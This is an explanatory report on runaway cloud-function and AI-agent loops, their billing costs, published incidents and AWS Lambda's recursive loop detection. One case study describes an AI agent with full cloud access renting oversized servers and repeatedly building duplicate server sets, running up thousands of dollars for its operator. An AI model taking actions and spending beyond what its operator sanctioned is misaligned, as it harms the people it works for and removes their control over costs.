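# Functions and agents that trigger themselves: runaway loops, their costs and the limits that stop them

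## How functions and agents come to start themselves

A runaway invocation is a process whose runs keep causing more runs, though no one intends them to continue and nothing in place will stop them. It can happen to cloud functions, small programs that a cloud company runs on its own machines whenever a particular event occurs. It can also happen to language-model agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task by calling software tools, because many agents can now set up their own later runs. In both cases the owner pays for each run, so a runaway costs money until it ends.

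### Events, triggers and payment per use

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells cloud functions under the name Lambda. AWS's *Creating event-driven architectures with Lambda* defines an event as anything that causes a function to run, such as a file upload, a web request, a scheduled time or a message in a queue. The developer connects the event to the function in advance, and that connection is the trigger. Some services push events straight to the function. When messages are held in a queue instead, Lambda checks the queue, takes messages off it and runs the function on them. A burst of orders can therefore wait in the queue while a slower payment function processes them.

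The developer manages no server, and Lambda starts more copies of a function when events arrive faster than one copy can handle them. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* lists a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous runs across all of an account's functions in one region. According to AWS, a single function can add 1,000 copies every ten seconds, so it can go from idle to the default limit in about ten seconds without anyone approving it.

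AWS charges for functions by use, at $0.20 per million requests plus $0.0000166667 per gigabyte-second (one gigabyte of memory held for one second). One of its sample bills, for a food-ordering app with three million requests in a month, comes to $2.73 after the free allowance.

Suppose a function makes thumbnails of photographs that customers upload to a folder. Each upload triggers the function, which saves a smaller copy. If the function saves that copy to the same folder, the copy counts as a new upload, so the function runs again on the thumbnail and saves another copy, which triggers it again. AWS's *Process Amazon S3 event notifications with Lambda* warns about this case, in which the function "indirectly triggers itself" (S3 is AWS's file storage). The remedy is to use two buckets, which are S3's top-level containers, or to restrict the trigger to files whose names begin with a set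 prefix. The thumbnail exercise in AWS's *Tutorial* uses a second bucket whose name ends in "-resized".

A function can also trigger itself through a queue. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* gives the example of a function that writes a message to the same queue that invokes it. AWS adds that a common cause is setting the variables for the event source and the target to the same value. A design with two buckets can therefore still loop if both variables are mistakenly set to the same bucket.

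### How an agent causes its own next run

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a surrounding program, often called the harness. The software company exe.dev shows the central loop in about ten lines of code in *expensively quadratic*. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model. If the output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and calls the model again with the result. Otherwise, the loop waits for the user. One run can include many calls to the model, and a turn limit caps their number.

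Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. They set separate rates for new input, output, storing text in a cache and reading it back. In exe.dev's example, which uses Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.5, a million tokens cost $5 as new input, $25 as output and $0.50 when read from the cache.

None of this yet takes the agent past the end of a run. For that it needs a follow-up job, a future run that the agent itself creates, and an agent with the means to do so is a self-scheduling agent. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, compared three ways of waking an agent over several weeks of replayed news and market data:

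- a timer, where the model names a length of time and the agent loop resumes when it has passed;
- a background script, which the model writes and which hands control back to the model when some condition holds;
- scheduled jobs, one-time or recurring, which the agent can create, change and delete.

An agent can also start a subagent (a second agent with its own task) or send a message that wakes another agent. If the other agent replies, the reply wakes the first one, so two agents that each answer every message can keep waking each other without a timer. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no adequate limit, of which 14 were chats between agents with no cap on the number of turns. They worked from source code, so the count covers loops that could run on, whether or not any had.

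Models seem to vary a good deal in how readily they use such means. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with agents built on the OpenClaw software, the agents could use regular wake-ups and scheduled jobs but very rarely did. Instead, they asked their human operators for instructions, even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Bugs that disabled scheduling for some agents in the first days may partly explain this. The agents in *ReLiveGym* kept themselves going for simulated weeks, as their task required, but several slept through whole days of work. Other systems, such as the one in *Springdrift* (2026), let the agent manage its own schedule as a normal feature.

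A developer writes a cloud function's trigger before the function runs, so a colleague can read it beforehand. A self-scheduling agent may write the equivalent of a trigger during a run, in ordinary language, in response to something it has just read. As a result, the code that people reviewed may not contain the loop.

### Loops, chains and trees

A chain is a series of runs that starts with one event, where each run causes the next. A chain that keeps returning to the same function or job is a loop. The thumbnail function is the simplest example.

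A chain can also continue indefinitely without repeating a step. Suppose an agent finishes a report and schedules a job to check it. That job schedules another to review the check, under a new name and with new instructions, and the review leads to a further job. No job name recurs, but the process is no closer to ending than the thumbnail function was.

When one run causes several, the runs form a tree. A thumbnail function that saves three sizes of each image to the folder that triggers it has a fan-out of three. Each run causes three more, so the number of new runs triples at every step. A tree can also contain loops, as this one does, because the same function keeps triggering itself. An agent produces a tree when it gives parts of its task to subagents that divide their parts among further subagents, and every job in that tree may be different.

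### What makes a process a runaway

Agents work by repeating steps, so repetition alone is not a fault. Hou and colleagues consider it a fault when the repeating path has no effective bound. An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole path without relying on the model to stop. One of their examples is a program that keeps calling a model for as long as the model's output requests a web search. This loop presumably usually ends, but they count it as unbounded because the model's output controls when it ends and the code has no cap on calls and no time limit.

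A firm limit can also fail because it applies to the wrong thing. Lambda cuts off a standard run after 15 minutes, but that doesn't stop a thumbnail loop whose runs last a second each. A turn limit has the same weakness when an agent schedules itself, because each run can end within its limit of, say, twenty turns and the next starts again from zero. Hou and colleagues describe the corresponding error inside a single program, where a cap on an inner agent call doesn't limit the outer cycle.

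The other half of the definition is that nobody intended the process to keep running. Some developers build functions that invoke themselves on purpose, and AWS provides a setting that permits it. A monitoring agent that wakes every hour for a year is also working as intended if its owner wants a year of monitoring. A deliberate service and a runaway can leave identical logs, so software that reads only the log cannot tell them apart, and someone has to declare which processes should continue. A process can also be useless without being a runaway. In one of the *ReLiveGym* trials, a model did nothing at every scheduled wake-up. This wasted money, but it was not a runaway because the experimenters wanted the schedule to run and had set a fixed budget that would end it.

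### Other causes of a sudden bill

Runaway loops and heavy real traffic both make a function scale up and raise its bill. A runaway loop continues even after all the customers have left, whereas runs from real traffic stop because each one starts with a separate customer action.

In a retry storm, failed requests multiply. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference cuts its capacity to 600, retries push the load up to 1,400, and the service remains overloaded even after its full capacity returns. Microsoft (2026) warns of the same effect when many copies of a cloud function retry immediately and indefinitely. The thumbnail loop needs no failure, because each successful run triggers the next. Retry storms and runaway loops still overlap, because a program that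 will retry forever against its owner's wishes meets the definition of a runaway. Retries with no limit were the largest group among the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, accounting for 17 of them.

An outsider with a stolen key can make calls using the owner's credentials. The outsider's requests start these runs, so the owner's code may have no faults.

Denial of wallet is an attack that needs no stolen key. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021), the first academic treatment of the attack, defines it as deliberately and continually invoking serverless cloud functions until the bill exhausts the victim's finances. The older denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until the site goes down. A cloud function scales to meet the flood, so the site may stay up while its owner pays for every request. Kelly and colleagues also describe a "leech", a program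 that calls the function indefinitely at a rate low enough to pass for genuine visitors. They knew of no publicly recorded attack when they wrote, so their account of the methods was theoretical.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to agents. The attacker controls what one of the agent's tools returns and pads the result with extra text. The agent keeps that text in its context, and processing it again adds to the bill on every later call. This differs from a runaway because someone intends the spending. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an attacker may set off a loop that the developer left unbounded. The same limit would then stop the loop whether an attacker or an accident started it.

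### What a chain costs

If every run costs about the same, the arithmetic is short:

cost of a chain = number of runs × cost per run

spending rate = runs per hour × cost per run

The comparison below uses invented cases. The function is allocated 128 megabytes of memory and runs for a tenth of a second, which at AWS's prices costs about 41 cents per million runs. It restarts immediately after each run. The agent runs once an hour and costs a dollar each time. The figures for the function exclude the free allowance and any storage charges.

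| Invented case | Runs per hour | Cost per hour | Cost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function loop, one copy at a time | 36,000 | $0.015 | $10.58 |
| Function loop, 1,000 copies at a time | 36,000,000 | $14.70 | $10,584 |
| Agent loop, one run per hour | 1 | $1.00 | $720 |

Over the same period, the slow agent loop costs 68 times as much as the single fast function loop. After a hundred runs, the function loop has lasted ten seconds and cost 0.004 cents, whereas the agent loop has lasted about four days and cost $100. The same limit on the number of runs therefore allows very different running times and costs, and an alert for sudden bursts of activity would probably miss the agent loop.

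In the second row, the cheap function becomes expensive because each new photograph starts another chain of runs that never ends. A single chain does not grow, since each run causes exactly one more, but a thousand photographs start enough chains to fill the account's default allowance.

The cost per run must include everything the run uses. *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, from the newsletter Good Tech Things, describes a hypothetical function that repeatedly downloads and re-uploads a file, and estimates that it could produce a five-figure bill overnight with only one copy running. At one run a second for ten hours, a $10,000 bill is roughly 28 cents a run. That is thousands of times Lambda's own charge for a short run, so data transfer and storage would have to account for nearly all of the bill.

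For agents, the cost per run may not stay constant. Each call to the model normally includes the whole conversation so far, and the provider charges for all of it again. Zhang and colleagues give the total input over N calls as

N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

where P is the length of the opening prompt and T the average length of each tool result. The model processes the prompt N times, the first result N − 1 times, the second N − 2 times, and so on down, and that sum produces the second term. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and results of 2,000 (again invented), ten calls take 190,000 input tokens and a hundred calls take 10.9 million. Ten times the calls require 57 times the input, with no attacker involved.

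Caching lowers the cost of a session, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. In Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs*, a hypothetical session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs $2.32 after 20 turns and $21.34 after 100. exe.dev spent $12.93 on a real coding conversation, and cache reads made up 87% of that total by the end.

The same growth occurs from one run to the next if each follow-up job loads the history of the earlier ones. Suppose the hourly agent's first run costs a dollar and each later run costs two cents more than the one before. A hundred runs then cost $199 instead of $100. Starting each job with an empty history avoids the increase. A harness can also limit it by discarding the oldest material, as Jin and colleagues did for most of their tasks once the history passed 60,000 tokens. This limits the cost of each call but not the number of runs the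 agent can schedule.

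## Recorded runaways and what caused each

Several owners of programs that ran away or repeated too often have published what happened, usually with the bill. The best known is Milkie Way, a seven-person startup that ran up about $72,000 in Google Cloud charges in March 2020 while testing a program that read web pages.

### Milkie Way and the missing stop condition

Developers shared the story under headlines such as *Google Cloud (over)Run*, but the fullest account is *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, by Milkie Way's founder, Sudeep Chauhan. The company was building Announce, an app for local announcements, and wanted to fill it with earthquake alerts and local news before users had added anything. The team planned to collect this material from the web with a program, which they first ran as a cloud function, but Google stopped functions after about nine minutes, too soon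 to get through a long list of pages.

The team therefore moved to Cloud Run, a Google service that starts more copies of a program as requests arrive, and gave each copy only one page to read so that none could time out. Each copy sent the addresses it found back to the service as new requests, and other copies read those pages in parallel. The program kept its data in Firestore, a database in Google's Firebase platform that charges for each record read or written.

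According to Chauhan, the program had no condition for stopping and did not check whether it had already read a page. If two pages linked to each other, each visit to one caused a visit to the other, and the other links on both pages started new chains every time. Cloud Run's default settings allowed 1,000 copies with 80 requests each, or 80,000 requests at once. If every page had ten links, the program would pass that number in five steps.

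The two omissions need separate fixes. A list of pages already read would have stopped the program from circling between A and B, but it would still have followed links to new pages across the web. A limit on the number of steps would have ended every chain, though with ten links on each page, the fifth step alone could trigger 100,000 requests.

During the test, new log entries stopped appearing and the team concluded that the program had finished, but it was still running in the background. The next evening Chauhan found several emails from Google. Google had automatically moved the Firebase account from its free plan to a paid one, spending had passed the $7 budget, and Chauhan's card, which had a $100 limit, had declined the payment. The team had expected, at worst, to exceed the free plan's daily allowance. The $7 budget was only an alert, which sends a message when recorded spending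 passes a threshold but does not stop the spending by itself.

The billing page showed about $5,000 when Chauhan opened it, $15,000 five minutes later and $25,000 after twenty minutes. Two hours later the figure settled at just under $72,000.

Nearly all of that money went on database reads. Brown (2021), in *How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill*, gives the exact number of reads, and Chauhan gives the price, $0.06 per 100,000:

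116,222,164,695 ÷ 100,000 × $0.06 = $69,733

About $2,300 remains for everything else, including 33 million writes and 16,022 hours of running time on Cloud Run. The program made roughly 3,500 reads for every write. Perhaps each run searched a growing collection of records, but Chauhan does not break the reads down.

The "two hours" in Chauhan's title is the time spent watching the total climb, a day after the test began. Brown writes that the developers noticed the problem two hours into the test, which does not fit the founder's timeline. It does not fit the running time either, since 16,022 hours spread over 1,000 copies is about 16 hours each. Reads peaked at about a billion a minute, which cost $600 a minute and would have used up the $7 budget in less than a second. At that rate, all 116 billion reads could have happened in just under two hours, so two hours is roughly the shortest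 time in which the program could have spent the money.

Google suspended the company's accounts after the card failed, and the team turned off billing and closed the services. Because every project used the same card, the suspension also took down Announce, three days before its planned launch. Google took about ten days to respond and eventually waived the bill.

Chauhan calculates that a limit of two copies would have made the test 500 times cheaper. The bill would then have been $144, about twenty times the budget, and the loop would have continued at the lower rate until someone stopped it.

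### The Cloudflare bill

Schram's *My $5/month Cloudflare bill hit $4,868 because of an infinite loop* describes two faulty programs that wrote billions of rows to a database in January 2026. Despite the title, nothing in this case appears to have triggered itself. The internet company Cloudflare, which runs the database, D1, charges $1 for each million rows written after the first 50 million. Schram, who works alone, normally wrote about 200 rows an hour.

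The first program collected data from the code-hosting site GitHub. On every scan, it inserted records already in the database, causing about 910 million needless writes in four days. Schram found the fault quickly and fixed it on January 5.

The second fault began six days later and cost more. Schram had an archive of 1.4 million Australian historical records and a program that prepared them for search. On a schedule, the program fetched a batch of records, turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and wrote the results to D1. But it did not record its progress, so from January 11 to 14 every run fetched the same batch. Every write succeeded and the logs showed no errors. Schram was busy with other work and did not look at the dashboard.

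Schram says the second program wrote 3.45 billion rows in total, although the daily counts in the same article add up to 3.52 billion. The rows cost $3,434. On the worst day, the program wrote 1.42 billion rows, about a thousand times the number of records in the archive.

In Schram's description, the schedule started every run and no run caused the next, so this was an ordinary job that repeated its work. Deleting the schedule would have ended the repetition without any change to the program.

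The schedule alone doesn't easily explain the row count, however. Such schedules normally fire at most once a minute, and even at that rate the worst day averages nearly a million rows per run. Either the batches were enormous or the program also looped within each run. Cloudflare's director of customer support, who reviewed the case, called it an infinite write loop, which would fit the second explanation, though a loop within a run is still different from a function that triggers itself.

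The $4,868 in the title is Schram's estimate, but the invoice came to $4,586.64. Schram asked Cloudflare to waive it on February 1 and attached a day-by-day audit of the writes. While support staff had the request on hold with the engineers, the automated billing system warned of suspension for non-payment and disabled two of Schram's services. Cloudflare waived the full amount on February 19, a day after Schram complained on Reddit.

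Schram found two other large D1 bills, neither caused by a loop. In one, a developer left out the clause in a database command that restricts it to certain rows, so every incoming request rewrote the whole table. The owner reported a charge of more than $5,000 in under ten seconds. At $1 per million rows, this would mean five billion rows in ten seconds, more than three times what Schram's program wrote on its worst day, so the reported time is hard to believe. In the other, a first-time user owed $3,200 because the database had no index, the structure that lets it find a row without searching the whole table. The number of requests may have been normal in both cases, but each request read or wrote far too many rows.

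### The agent that rented servers to scan DN42

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that connects large internet providers. On May 9, 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on DN42's registry site. The writer said it was an AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network, and asked the administrators to register it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The agent said its instructions forbade it to write code in repositories, and that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its Amazon Web Services key would expire.

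The operator had therefore restricted what the agent could write but not which cloud resources it could rent. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had full access to the AWS account. The agent decided the scan needed five servers with 48 processors each, load balancers (which share traffic among servers) and Lambda functions. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

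The agent had listed its equipment in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds everything a template lists. It then applied the template repeatedly, and each time AWS built another set. AWS does not allow two sets in the same region to share a name, so the agent presumably gave each one a new name.

The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, and shut the agent down. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. If the first five servers had caused the whole charge in 24 hours, each would have cost about $54 an hour, many times the usual rent for a machine of that size, so the duplicate sets and the network traffic must account for most of the charge.

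Some of the traffic was hostile. Lan Tian recounts that DN42 members misled the agent in their chat channel and tried to make it waste outgoing data, which AWS charges for, so part of the bill may count as denial of wallet.

The agent did create one job of its own, a subagent that it sent into the chat channel, according to a Korean-language summary, *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*. In the published accounts, though, the subagent was there to talk, and the expense came from repeatedly building servers.

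The key's expiry date would have done little to limit the cost. At $272 an hour, a full week would have cost nearly $46,000. Servers that are already running keep costing money after the key that created them expires or the agent is stopped, so someone also has to delete them.

Almost all the evidence comes from one side. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, notes that readers need an account to see the original request and that the mailing-list message is missing from the public archive. Accounts of the bill and the operator's reactions rely on Lan Tian's write-up and on what the operator told DN42 members.

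InfoQ reports the DN42 case alongside that of a three-person agency that AWS charged $14,000 in a single day. Thieves had taken access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for accessing AI models. The agency had been testing a chatbot and expected to pay less than $100. Both owners found out from a card charge, partly because AWS's billing data can lag by a day. The agency's software had not run away, and disabling the stolen keys would have stopped the calls.

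### The $47,000 conversation

In the most repeated story about agents, four of them supposedly talked to each other for eleven days. Teja Kusireddy first told it in 2025, and later retellings disagree on whether the agents were conversing or retrying a failed request. The difference affects the remedy because a cap on retries only limits repeated failures, and two agents can answer each other indefinitely without any call failing.

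The versions closest to the original account support the explanation that a conversation between agents caused the runaway. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the experience of GetOnStack, a company that used several agents to research market data, and attributes the cost to an "infinite conversation loop" that nobody detected for eleven days. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* tells the story in the first person and gives the same cause. The team had built the agents with LangChain, a software library, and connected them through Agent-to-Agent, a standard for messages between agents. Neither version says that a failed request kept the loop going.

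The dollar figures are less consistent. ZenML gives a total of $47,000 over four weeks, and Data Party THU reports that the weekly bill rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. That leaves $28,473 for the two middle weeks. If the bill rose every week, the third week cost at most $18,400 and the second at least $10,073. But an eleven-day loop that ended with the fourth week would have started in the third, after more than $10,000 had already been spent. Either the loop was not the only cause or one of the figures is wrong.

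The team eventually shut the system down. Neither version of the story mentions a refund, so the company presumably paid. It spent the next six weeks building message queues, monitoring and cost controls, and then began developing a product to sell to others deploying groups of agents. The story may be true, but the product gave the company a reason to tell it, and no invoice or log has circulated with it.

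Heavy traffic between agents can also be intended. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that in one week, turns started by messages from other agents made up 57% of the company's Claude usage, measured in weighted tokens, while turns started by people made up about 20%. The median turn started by another agent's message carried about 500,000 tokens of earlier text. On Claude Opus 4.5, reading that much text costs $0.25 at the cached price of $0.50 per million tokens, or $2.50 at the full input price, before the model writes a reply.

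SoluTerminal's agents were doing work the company wanted, so this was not a runaway, but it was partly avoidable. The agents had been asking another agent for a share of the company's computers. The company replaced those requests with an ordinary lock, a marker that a program must hold before it uses the machine, which needs no model call. SoluTerminal considers it too early to measure the saving.

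### The cases by cause

The table sorts the cases by what drove the cost. Each hourly rate is the published cost divided by the time it covers, except for Milkie Way, where the rate is the cost of reads at their peak.

| Cause | Case | Duration | Spending per hour | Bill and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trigger | Milkie Way's page reader | Up to about a day | $36,000 at the peak | About $72,000; Google waived it |
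| Schedule set by a person | Schram's archive program | Four days | $59 on the worst day | $3,434 of a $4,586.64 invoice; Cloudflare waived it |
| One oversized action | D1 command that rewrote a whole table | Under ten seconds, by the owner's account | No reliable figure | Over $5,000; outcome unknown |
| Oversized action, then repeated | DN42 agent's servers | About a day | $272 | $6,531.30; AWS reduced it to $1,894 |
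| Agents answering each other | GetOnStack's four agents | Eleven days | $110 in the fourth week | $47,000; no refund mentioned |
| Stolen key | Agency's Bedrock account | One day | $583 | $14,000; outcome unknown |
| Retry without limit | None of these cases | | | |

GetOnStack's agents spent at less than half the rate of the DN42 agent, but their $47,000 bill was seven times as large because nobody checked on them for eleven days. At its peak rate, Milkie Way's program could have spent that much in about 80 minutes. An alarm would need very different thresholds to catch GetOnStack's runaway and Milkie Way's.

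The empty row is a little surprising, since such retries were the largest group in Hou and colleagues' survey of agent code. A retry loop may often end when the failing service recovers, before it costs enough to be worth writing about.

Of these cases, only Milkie Way's clearly involved a cloud program triggering itself. None of the accounts traces a bill to an agent that kept creating its own follow-up jobs. The DN42 agent came closest. It used one subagent, but that was not the main expense. GetOnStack's agents kept one another running through messages, but neither version of that account mentions timers, schedules or new subagents. So far, the evidence for the danger of an agent that keeps scheduling itself comes more from what agents can do and from faults found in their code than from these bills.

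The stories also don't show how often runaways happen. An owner who loses $40 to a loop will probably fix it and say nothing, and a large company may absorb a much bigger loss without telling anyone. Owners with frightening bills have reasons to publish, including the hope of a waiver. Some also have a remedy to offer. GetOnStack was developing its product, and Schram released, as free software, the spending controls built after the invoice. Agents have been able to schedule their own work for a much shorter time than cloud functions have had triggers, so a small number of published cases is a poor guide to how many there will be.

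## How AWS Lambda detects a recursive loop

Since July 2023, AWS has automatically stopped many functions that trigger themselves, usually after about 16 runs. This feature, called recursive loop detection, is free and on by default. Today it would stop the thumbnail function that saves copies to its own folder, if the function uses a recent enough version of AWS's software library.

### Counting an order that keeps coming back

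*Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, explains the feature with an order-processing system. New orders wait in a source queue in SQS, AWS's queue service. Lambda takes an order off this queue and runs a function, which should process the order and send the result to a destination queue. A wrong setting makes the function send the result back to the source queue instead, so Lambda runs the function again on its own output.

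The returned message may look like any other order. Lambda recognises it by a tracing header, a line of text that travels with the message. AWS also uses these headers for X-Ray, a service for following a request through several programs, but developers don't have to turn X-Ray on for loop detection to work. One field of the header, called Lineage, holds a count of the function's runs in the current chain. In the order system, the count works like this:

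1. An order arrives in the source queue, and Lambda runs the function for the first time.
2. The function sends the processed order to the source queue. It does this through AWS's software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for calling AWS services, and the SDK attaches the tracing header.
3. Lambda raises the function's count in the Lineage field by one.
4. Lambda picks up the returned message, finds that the count is still low enough, and runs the function again.
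5. After about 16 runs, Lambda refuses the next one and returns an error called RecursiveInvocationException.

Puthran and colleagues show a sample header that ends in `Lineage=43e12f0f:5`. The characters before the colon are a hash, a short code computed from longer data, that identifies the order function. The 5 means this chain has already run the function five times, so about eleven runs remain. AWS may change the format, and Puthran and colleagues tell developers not to build anything that depends on it.

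*Add Recursion Detection middleware to all SDK requests* (wty-Bryant, 2023) changed the SDK for the Go programming language so that it checks whether a program is running inside Lambda. If so, the SDK copies the current tracing header into each outgoing request, unless the request already has one. The SDK only passes the header along, which is consistent with the description of Lambda doing the counting. Because the SDK leaves an existing header in place, a developer who writes a tracing header by hand could accidentally lose the count.

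AWS describes the threshold as the number of times the same event invokes the function, but the events don't seem to have to be identical. In a test in *AWS Lambda and S3 Just Got Smarter*, each run of a function uploaded a randomly named text file to the S3 bucket that triggered it, and Lambda still stopped the loop after exactly 16 runs and 16 files. The count therefore seems to depend on which run caused which, and a function can't reset it by changing the name of its output.

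### What one chain's limit leaves running

Each new order starts a chain with its own count. AWS says Lambda still runs the function for its other triggers after stopping a loop. For example, if the order function also answers requests from a website, customers can still use the site.

The fault remains, however, so every new order still goes through the function about 16 times and never reaches the destination queue. A thousand orders would cause about 16,000 runs, and more if the function sent several messages per run, since each message carries its own count.

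Lambda limits the number of runs but not their cost. At the prices used earlier, 16 runs of a small function, each lasting a tenth of a second, cost less than a thousandth of a cent in total. If each run also moved a large file and cost 28 cents, as in the hypothetical overnight bill, one chain would cost $4.48 before Lambda stopped it, and a thousand chains would cost $4,480.

### Revisit counters and depth counters

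Lambda counts how many times a chain of invocations has returned to the same function. A depth counter, by contrast, counts every step since the starting event, whichever functions ran. The two counts rise together if a single function triggers itself, but the depth count rises faster if the chain includes several functions.

According to AWS, Lambda also detects loops in which functions call one another. Lambda must therefore keep one function's count while the others run. The table compares the two counters on hypothetical chains in which each run triggers exactly one more. It assumes that both counters have a limit of exactly 16 and that Lambda counts each function separately, as the sample header implies.

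| Invented chain | Runs allowed by a revisit counter | Runs allowed by a depth counter |
|---|---|---|
| One function that triggers itself | 16 | 16 |
| Two functions that trigger each other | 32 | 16 |
| A ring of 20 functions | 320 | 16 |
| A line of 20 different functions that then ends | All 20 | 16, so the last four never run |
| An endless series of new functions | No limit | 16 |

In a ring of *k* functions, the chain must go round 16 times before it tries to run any function a seventeenth time. The number of runs allowed is therefore

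16 × *k*

The same reasoning gives an upper limit for a chain of any shape. A chain that keeps going must eventually repeat functions, because an account has a finite number of them. If the account has *n* functions and one chain can run each of them at most 16 times, the chain can't exceed 16 × *n* runs, which is 800 in an account with 50 functions.

This makes a revisit counter a sensible choice for Lambda. Developers normally write a fixed set of functions in advance, and an order may properly pass through twenty of them between payment and delivery. A depth counter set at 16 would stop that order four steps early, so the owner would have to know the length of the longest legitimate chain and set the limit above it.

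The guarantee depends on *n* staying fixed. If each run can create and start a new function, no function needs to run twice, so the revisit counter never reaches its limit. A depth counter would still stop the chain.

### Batches, retries and refused messages

For efficiency, Lambda can pass a function several messages from a queue in one run. Puthran and colleagues explain that Lambda then checks the highest count in the batch and drops the whole batch if that count exceeds 16. If a batch contains nine new orders and one that has already gone round 16 times, Lambda drops all ten, although nothing is wrong with the new ones.

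Batching may also cause an order to reach the limit after fewer loops. A run appears to have only one tracing header, so everything it sends presumably carries a count based on the highest count it received. A new order that shares a batch with one on its twelfth round would then start its next round with a count of about 12 instead of 1. Handling one message at a time would avoid both effects but require more runs.

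Puthran and colleagues say that when a run fails and Lambda retries the same message, the retry does not count as recursion. Ordinary failures therefore don't trigger the safeguard, but loop detection also offers no protection against a message that fails and returns indefinitely.

A queue needs its own limit for that case. SQS counts how many times it has delivered each message, and the queue's owner can set a maximum. Once a message exceeds the maximum, SQS moves it to a dead-letter queue, which holds failed messages for someone to examine.

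When Lambda refuses a message from an SQS queue because of a loop, it returns an error to its component that polls the queue, which keeps retrying the message. Lambda blocks each retry without running the function, until the message exceeds the delivery limit and SQS moves it to the dead-letter queue. AWS notes that loop detection does not stop these retries early if the owner has set the delivery limit above 16.

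Events that don't come from a queue take other routes. Ngai and Murari, in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*, distinguish two kinds of call:

- In a synchronous call, the caller waits for an answer. It receives the error directly, and its own code has to deal with it.
- In an asynchronous call, the caller does not wait. Lambda sends the refused event to a dead-letter queue or another destination for failures, if the owner has configured one. Otherwise the event is presumably lost.

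The dead-letter queue can become part of a loop if it triggers the function that failed. AWS says Lambda stops that loop too, unless the owner has turned detection off.

### How the owner finds out

After Lambda stops a run, AWS emails the account's main and operations contacts, who may not include the developer. It also posts a notice on the account's Health Dashboard, a page that lists problems with AWS services. Both can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, and AWS sends at most one email per function every 24 hours.

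Lambda also publishes a count called RecursiveInvocationsDropped to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, as soon as it refuses a run. The owner can set an alarm for any count above zero, and Ngai and Murari recommend doing so for every function.

The delay matters even though each loop has already ended. If the order system receives 1,000 orders an hour, 3,500 can fail before the email arrives, after causing about 56,000 runs. Those runs may cost little, but 3,500 customers would be waiting for orders that had never reached the destination queue. An alarm on RecursiveInvocationsDropped could alert someone after the first few failures, who could then stop the function, for instance by setting its limit on simultaneous runs to zero.

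### How coverage grew

When AWS (2023) announced loop detection on July 13, 2023, the feature was available in 21 regions. It could follow chains that passed through SQS or through SNS, a service that sends each message to all its subscribers, and chains of functions that called each other directly. Owners had to contact AWS Support to turn it off.

AWS added loop detection settings for individual functions on August 20, 2024, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs* (2024). Ngai and Murari explain that AWS released these settings before extending detection to more services because some customers had built loops on purpose, and the wider detection would have stopped them. The settings let those customers exempt their functions in advance.

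Lambda's loop detection did not support S3 until October 9, 2024 (AWS, 2024), so it could not detect the thumbnail loop for almost 15 months after its launch.

The feature reached every commercial region on August 31, 2026, according to AWS (2026). Ten days later, AWS extended it to its Europe Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from the commercial regions (AWS, 2026).

AWS probably added EventBridge to Lambda's loop detection during 2026, but its notices do not show which month. EventBridge routes events between programs over channels called buses. According to AWS's current documentation, Lambda detects loops through custom buses, which customers create themselves. An earlier version of the documentation did not mention EventBridge and still excluded the regions in Mexico and New Zealand. The announcements of August and September 2026 gave only S3, SQS and SNS as examples.

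The word "custom" has also become ambiguous. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Enhanced Custom Event Buses for EventBridge* (2026) reports a new kind of bus that several accounts can share. Serverless' *EventBridge Events*, a guide to a tool for deploying functions, calls the older kind "Custom Event Bus - Classic" and the new kind "Custom Event Bus". AWS's page on loop detection does not distinguish between them. A developer who relies on either could build a small loop, as in the S3 test, and check that Lambda stops it. AWS's list also omits the default bus that every account has, so it is safer to assume that Lambda cannot detect a loop that passes through it.

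### Loops that Lambda cannot see

AWS gives DynamoDB, its database service, as an example of a service that Lambda cannot trace a loop through. If the order function saves each result in a DynamoDB table and every change to the table triggers the function, it will loop just as it would if it sent the order back to the source queue, but Lambda will not stop it.

Lambda probably misses this loop because of DynamoDB, not the SDK. wty-Bryant's change applies to all SDK requests, so DynamoDB presumably receives the tracing header when the function saves the order. But only the supported services attach the count to the events they send to Lambda, and DynamoDB is not one of them. When the change to the table starts the next run, that run has no record of the earlier ones.

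Ngai and Murari state that Lambda detects a loop only if every service in it supports detection. If an order passes from SQS to a function, then to DynamoDB, then to another function and back to SQS, Lambda does not detect the loop because DynamoDB does not support detection.

A function can also call its own web address with an ordinary web request instead of using the SDK. That request would presumably carry no count unless the developer added the header. Milkie Way's page reader, which ran on Google's cloud, sent new requests to its own service in a similar way. Even with a working count, it could have run an enormous number of times before any one chain of requests reached its sixteenth run, because each page had many links.

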